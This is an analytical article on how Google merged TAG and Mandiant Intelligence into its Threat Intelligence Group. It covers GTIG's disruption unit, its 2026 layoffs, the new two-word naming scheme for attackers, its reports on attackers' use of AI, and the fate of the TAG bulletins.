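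The group was probably still in Google Cloud in mid-2026, or at least the part that came from Mandiant was. When Business Insider reported layoffs that June, it treated GTIG as part of the cloud division. GTIG also published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on Google Cloud's blog in September, but that is weaker evidence, since a team can keep its old blog after a reorganisation.

### The disruption unit

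In August 2025 Joyce told a conference that Google was starting a cyber "disruption unit" and looking for partners, according to CyberScoop's *Google previews cyber ‘disruption unit’ as U.S. government, industry weigh going heavier*. She formally launched the unit in her RSA Conference talk the following March. The unit aims to take away the accounts, servers and other resources that attackers need, preferably before the attackers reach their targets.

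Its methods include getting court orders against attackers' web infrastructure, exposing hacking groups publicly and changing Google's products to make them harder to abuse. It does not "hack back", which means breaking into attackers' own systems. Joyce ruled this out, according to Washington Technology's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’* (2026). Some in Congress wanted to let companies hack back, but CyberScoop described the legislation as stalled.

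The unit very likely belongs to GTIG. When Joyce previewed it, she described finding campaigns to take down as something "we're doing in the Google Threat Intelligence Group", and Washington Technology reports that Google's threat intelligence arm launched it. People outside the group are also involved. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, said at the launch that the aim was "not just about disabling things within the Google ecosystem" and that Google wanted to work with more partners.

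It is less clear how much of this was new. TAG had been getting attackers' accounts closed for years, and GTIG carried out the UNC2814 shutdown a month before the official launch. Lawfare had already described Google's action against IPIDEA, a service that routed traffic through other people's home internet connections, as apparently one of the unit's first operations. Neither CyberScoop nor Washington Technology names a head or gives the unit's size. The unit could be a team with its own staff, or a name for work GTIG's analysts were already doing, now with more use of the courts.

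### Staffing and layoffs

Google does not seem to have published a headcount for GTIG. The two teams' pre-merger figures give a rough idea of its initial size but don't include people who have joined or left since.

Google laid off some GTIG staff in June 2026. PPC Land's *Google quietly cut its cyber threat team while betting billions on AI* summarises Business Insider's report that Google had laid off staff across its cloud division, including at Mandiant, over about two weeks. The cuts reached GTIG on 4 June, the day Joyce testified to Congress about AI and security. Business Today's *Google Cloud cuts jobs across cybersecurity division* (2026) relies on the same report, so it adds little confirmation. Andrew Kopcienski, a principal threat intelligence analyst, confirmed the GTIG cuts on LinkedIn, where he wrote that he had lost his job "alongside a lot of other great folks" in the group.

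Google did not say how many people it laid off. A spokesperson said only that the company regularly reviews its internal structures. One person familiar with the cuts told Business Insider that in at least one case Google had cited a need to reinvest in areas such as AI. Falling sales are an unlikely explanation, because the cloud division's revenue had grown 63% in the first quarter of the year. PPC Land reports nothing that ties the layoffs to the merger of TAG and Mandiant Intelligence, though mergers often leave two people doing similar work. Kopcienski had come to Google through iSIGHT, FireEye and Mandiant, but one analyst's background isn't enough to tell whether the Mandiant side lost more people than TAG's.

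## How far the two teams have become one

If TAG and Mandiant Intelligence were fully integrated, their analysts would share one set of records on attackers and one set of names for them. They would publish research jointly, and their findings would reach both Google's own products and the customers who pay for its intelligence. Outsiders can check the names and publications fairly well, but the records are internal, so the evidence about them is mostly indirect.

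### The old names

Until July 2026, Google had two systems for naming attackers. Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game* explains that Mandiant mostly used a prefix for the type of attacker, followed by a number. APT, for "advanced persistent threat", marked groups that mostly spy for governments, such as APT1. FIN marked groups that steal for profit, such as FIN6. UNC marked clusters that were still uncategorized. A fourth prefix, TEMP, apparently short for "temporary", came before a word instead of a number, as in TEMP.Hermit.

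TAG named groups with single code words, such as FROZENLAKE, ICECAP and COLDRIVER for Russian groups and MUDDYCOAST and CALANQUE (a steep rocky inlet) for Iranian ones. TAG probably chose cold words for Russia and coastal ones for Iran, but a reader who didn't know the pattern would have learned nothing about a group from its name.

Having two names for each group was more than a nuisance, because the teams often couldn't be sure that they drew the group's boundaries in the same place. Analysts rarely see the people behind an attack. They see servers, malware, email accounts and targets, and infer that one group is responsible when enough of these overlap, so teams with different evidence will find different overlaps.

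Suppose a spy agency has one unit that steals email passwords and another that breaks into company networks. TAG, watching Gmail, might define a group around the first unit's phishing accounts, while Mandiant, called in after a break-in, might define one around the second unit's malware. If both units use the same server and only Mandiant sees this, Mandiant might treat them as one group while TAG still tracks only the first unit.

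Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, gave much the same reason for creating its own names. In a report on new malware, it had called the attackers GALLIUM, Microsoft's name for them, because it knew of no common name. But using that name tied Unit 42's assessment to Microsoft's definition of the group, which was based on different evidence.

TAG and Mandiant therefore had good reason to use different names while they belonged to different companies. TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats* points out that once Google owned both, the same activity could appear under two Google labels, depending on which team wrote the report. This continued after the merger. The group's first report, in October 2024, used a Mandiant-style label, UNC5812. A year later, another GTIG report, Shields (2025), used the name COLDRIVER for a Russian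 group throughout its opening and mentioned Mandiant's label, UNC4057, only as an alias.

### The new names

On 24 July 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) began to replace both systems with two-word names. The first word identifies the attacker. GTIG prefers a word already used in public reports. If there isn't a suitable one, it generates a word at random and analysts check it. The second word gives the category: RELIC for Russian groups, CASTLE for Chinese groups, NEPTUNE for North Korean groups, ION for Iranian groups and COMET for cybercriminals.

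When an attacker fits two categories, GTIG uses the one it considers more important for defending against that attacker. A North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, for example, could be a NEPTUNE or a COMET.

For the Russian group Sandworm, Mandiant used the name APT44 and TAG used FROZENBARENTS. Readers of both teams' work had to know already that these were the same group, and neither name clearly indicated Russia. GTIG now calls it SANDWORM RELIC. The first word is the name that most of the industry already uses, and readers who have learned five categories can tell from the second where the group comes from.

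Before making a change like this, analysts have to decide whether the two old names covered the same activity. If TAG had attributed a phishing campaign to FROZENBARENTS and Mandiant had filed it under a separate UNC label, they would have to choose where it now belongs. GTIG did not describe how many such cases there were or how it settled them.

On 30 July GTIG added a list of 36 renamed groups to its announcement. Seven of them have two earlier names, which by their style are one from each team:

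| Country | TAG's code word | Mandiant's label | New name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | FROZENBARENTS | APT44 | SANDWORM RELIC |
| Russia | FROZENLAKE | APT28 | LAKE RELIC |
| Russia | ICECAP | APT29 | ICE RELIC |
| Russia | COLDRIVER | UNC4057 | COLD RELIC |
| Iran | CALANQUE | APT42 | CALANQUE ION |
| Iran | MUDDYCOAST | TEMP.Zagros | MUDDY ION |
| North Korea | MASAN | UNC1069 | MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE |

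Seven is best read as the minimum number of these groups that the teams had in common. None of the 16 Chinese groups on the list has a TAG code word, yet TAG worked with Mandiant on the July 2024 report about one of them, APT41. The list also leaves out some older names. SecurityWeek's *Google Adopts New Threat Actor Naming System* gives TEMP.Noble, probably Mandiant's label before APT44, as another name for Sandworm, but GTIG does not list it.

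The new naming system draws on both teams' practices. In five of the seven cases, the first word seems to come from TAG's code word, probably because Mandiant used a number instead of a word. But GTIG kept Mandiant's UNC labels for attackers in the early stages of investigation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026), published four weeks after the change, follows up on earlier phishing by a cluster called UNC6293. Such a label can last for years. UNC2814, which sent commands through Google Sheets, became DARK CASTLE about nine years after analysts began tracking it.

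GTIG started by renaming several dozen of the most active groups and is renaming the rest gradually, so both old naming systems will stay in use for some time, at least for less active attackers.

### Criticism of the new names

*Google's solution to hacker name confusion? Yet another naming system*, a CyberScoop article by Otto, notes that Google's scheme closely resembles that of the security firm CrowdStrike, which pairs a word with an animal, such as BEAR for Russia and PANDA for China. Microsoft had replaced its own names in April 2023 with a weather-based system that produced names such as Strawberry Tempest and Pumpkin Sandstorm.

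In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced a project to match their names for the same groups, and Google and Mandiant agreed to contribute. The project was meant to make it easier to translate between the naming schemes, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike said they were not trying to impose a single one. TechRadar points out that Google's announcement of its new names did not mention the project.

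Google had answered part of this criticism in advance. GTIG wrote that it was keeping the system as simple as possible, partly so that people could match its names to other companies'. It also argued that no two organisations see the same attacks, so exact comparisons between the groups they track are rarely possible.

The argument about visibility is good, and it also explains why TAG's and Mandiant's groups could differ. CrowdStrike's name for Sandworm is Voodoo Bear. If Voodoo Bear includes attacks that Google assigns to someone else, a shared name would hide the disagreement. This supports Google having its own names, but Google already had two sets, one from TAG and one from Mandiant.

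Once the changeover is complete, Google will have one naming system instead of two, so the industry will have one fewer to follow. Until then, defenders have more names to learn. SecurityWeek lists 13 names for Sandworm besides APT44 and the new one, and years of old reports will still use them. A Mandiant customer who knew APT41 now has to remember SPIRE CASTLE. The new name indicates the group's country, but "spire" is no easier to connect with its past attacks than "41" was.

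Rivals had criticised Mandiant's numbers too. CrowdStrike conceded in *Naming Names* that a numbered system can grow forever, but complained that the numbers carry little information and had become hard to remember. CrowdStrike has an interest in praising its own method, but GTIG gave nearly the same reason for dropping the numbers. Forrester, a research firm, thinks all these nicknames do little to help security teams understand the threats they face.

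The confusion inside Google matters more for the merger than the industry's complaint does. A Google analyst who searches for Sandworm should no longer need to know which team first wrote the file.

### "Fully integrated" in 2024

According to CRN's paraphrase, Eric Doerr of Google Cloud said in May 2024 that the threat intelligence teams were fully integrated. Google began introducing shared names 26 months later.

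Both can be true if integration stopped short of merging the records. Analysts can share managers and search each other's files while still using two names for the same attacker. A database can list FROZENBARENTS as an alias of APT44 long before anyone chooses a common name. Renaming is also slow, because customers have built searches and reports around the old labels and someone has to compare the boundaries of each pair of groups. Doerr was speaking at the launch of a Google Cloud product, so he may have meant mainly the Google Cloud and Mandiant staff behind it, rather than TAG.

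But GTIG's own account casts doubt on the description "fully integrated". GTIG wrote in July 2026 that Mandiant and TAG had historically kept "distinct tracking systems", and that the creation of GTIG had made a "new, fused tracking system" necessary. A tracking system records which activity belongs to which attacker. The need to fuse the two systems after GTIG was created suggests that Google had not combined most of those records by May 2024.

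GTIG did not say when it combined the systems or whether it has finished. Google most likely merged management and tools by mid-2024, combined the records over the next two years, and changed the names last.

Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report on breaches, offers some direct evidence of shared records. GTIG keeps one kind of record for major campaigns, meaning efforts by one or more groups toward a single objective, and another for events in which several groups use similar methods, such as exploiting the same new flaw. It continuously updates both with technical traces and the industries affected. Both draw on data from Mandiant, which shows that Mandiant's evidence goes into GTIG's files. This is much weaker evidence that an analyst can open one file and find Mandiant's breach data next to signals from Gmail or Android.

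### The reports on misuse of AI

GTIG's reports on how attackers use AI are probably the best published example of the two teams' evidence appearing together. GTIG presented its November 2025 report as an update to a January 2025 analysis, and it has published several more since. It said the May 2026 report drew on Mandiant's breach investigations, Gemini (Google's AI model), and GTIG's own research.

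Google can learn different things about attackers' use of AI from Gemini and from breach investigations. If an attacker asks Gemini to help write malware, Google may be able to see the request, but it will often not know whether the malware worked or whom it was for. An investigator at a victim's site sees what the attacker did, including with AI tools that Google doesn't run. Mandiant, for instance, investigated a case in which a password-stealing program called QUIETVAULT used an AI tool already on the victim's machine. Google could easily have missed this if it had looked only at Gemini accounts.

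The September 2026 report depended heavily on a breach investigation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Mandiant's investigators traced a campaign to an attacker, probably after money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of written instructions to create a system that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. It fixed its own errors and changed its internet addresses without a human operator. According to CyberInsider, the report also drew on Google's tracking of attackers and on activity that its platform defences had detected.

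The main finding of the latest report, published on 16 November 2026, was that Russian-speaking hackers had used an AI system called exploit_agent to run what GTIG considers the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, credits the research to GTIG and Mandiant together, and adds that one such system exploited already patched flaws without human input. Such tools give up stealth for speed, so they leave many traces, usually in the logs of the attacked systems. This finding therefore probably came more from investigators than from Gemini. The report also covers misuse of Gemini itself.

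The bylines are a small sign of change. Aurora Blum and Kelli Vanderlee wrote the September 2024 report on threats to Mexico, which was a "joint blog" by two teams. By 2026 they were writing for a single team, Google Threat Intelligence Group, and were two of the four people who wrote its November report.

These reports show that GTIG can draw on both kinds of evidence, but it is easier to combine them in a report than to link them in a single case. It would be stronger proof that the two teams have become one if Google first noticed an attacker in Gemini and then, through Mandiant, found the same attacker inside a victim's network. The findings that the press covered in September and November include no such case.

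### Why Mandiant still signs reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *COLD RELIC* (2026) came out on 17 November, a day after the AI report, signed jointly by GTIG and Mandiant. It concerns the group that Shields, one of the paper's six authors, had called COLDRIVER a year earlier.

In 2025 Shields described COLDRIVER as known for targeting prominent people in non-governmental organisations, policy advisers and dissidents. The group had changed its malware five days after an earlier program, LOSTKEYS, was publicly exposed that May. The 2026 report adds evidence from inside organisations, where Mandiant had responded to a series of linked intrusions over the past year. In these, the group used one break-in to a cloud system to reach further victims. Mandiant and GTIG also linked the group to a 2026 breach at a US organisation, and found that data stolen in 2025 had helped the attackers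 get in.

Google never merged all of Mandiant into GTIG, which explains the double byline better than a merger still unfinished after two years. Mandiant Consulting remains separate, so a report that uses both its casework and GTIG's analysis has two names on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against automated attack tools published in October, has the same double byline.

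Bylines also don't reliably show who did the work. *Snow Flurries* (Glab, Ahmed and colleagues, April 2026) describes intruders who posed as IT helpdesk staff on Microsoft Teams. The report carries only Mandiant's byline, but its first sentence credits GTIG with identifying the campaign.

### What happened to the TAG bulletins

TAG's name lasted longest on its quarterly bulletin about influence campaigns. In November 2025, more than a year after GTIG began publishing, the third-quarter *TAG Bulletin* (2025) still listed Trust & Safety and the Threat Analysis Group in its byline. The fourth-quarter issue, which Google last updated on 29 January 2026, kept the TAG title.

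The next issue, Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026), does not mention TAG. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), published on 31 July, has only Trust & Safety in its byline.

The contents hardly changed with the title. Each issue lists, month by month, the number of channels or websites removed, their language and their political message. Google also kept closing YouTube channels belonging to the same large Chinese network, 10,100 in the last quarter under the TAG title and 5,952 in the first quarter under the new one. The drop probably has nothing to do with the new title, since the monthly numbers vary widely, from 105 in November 2025 to 6,280 in December.

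It is more surprising that GTIG did not replace TAG in the byline, because GTIG still studies influence campaigns. In June 2026 it published *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), an analysis of pro-Russian propaganda networks. Google may simply have removed an outdated name from a bulletin that Trust & Safety already helped to produce. Or Trust & Safety may have taken over the removals and left GTIG with the analysis, in which case part of TAG's old work is now done outside the merged group.

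### Whether findings reach products and customers

Google most clearly passes the test of getting findings to both its users and its customers. In the UNC5812 case, it did this through Safe Browsing and the Google Threat Intelligence product.

The new names reached the product's customers in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence's *Agentic Flows & API, and Threat Actor Naming Updates* (2026) announced them on 12 August, less than three weeks after GTIG made them public. Customers can still search for APT44 and find the group's new entry. The product also keeps the links to other companies' names and to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers and their methods.

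Google also uses the research to promote its products. On the day of the November AI report, it published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) on its main blog. The post presents the shift to autonomous attacks alongside a Google security product that uses Gemini to defend against them.

Nobody outside Google can tell how routinely the two teams exchange information. Google has published individual cases, but not how often a Mandiant investigation leads to a block in Gmail or Chrome, or how often a signal from those products leads Mandiant to a breach its client had missed.
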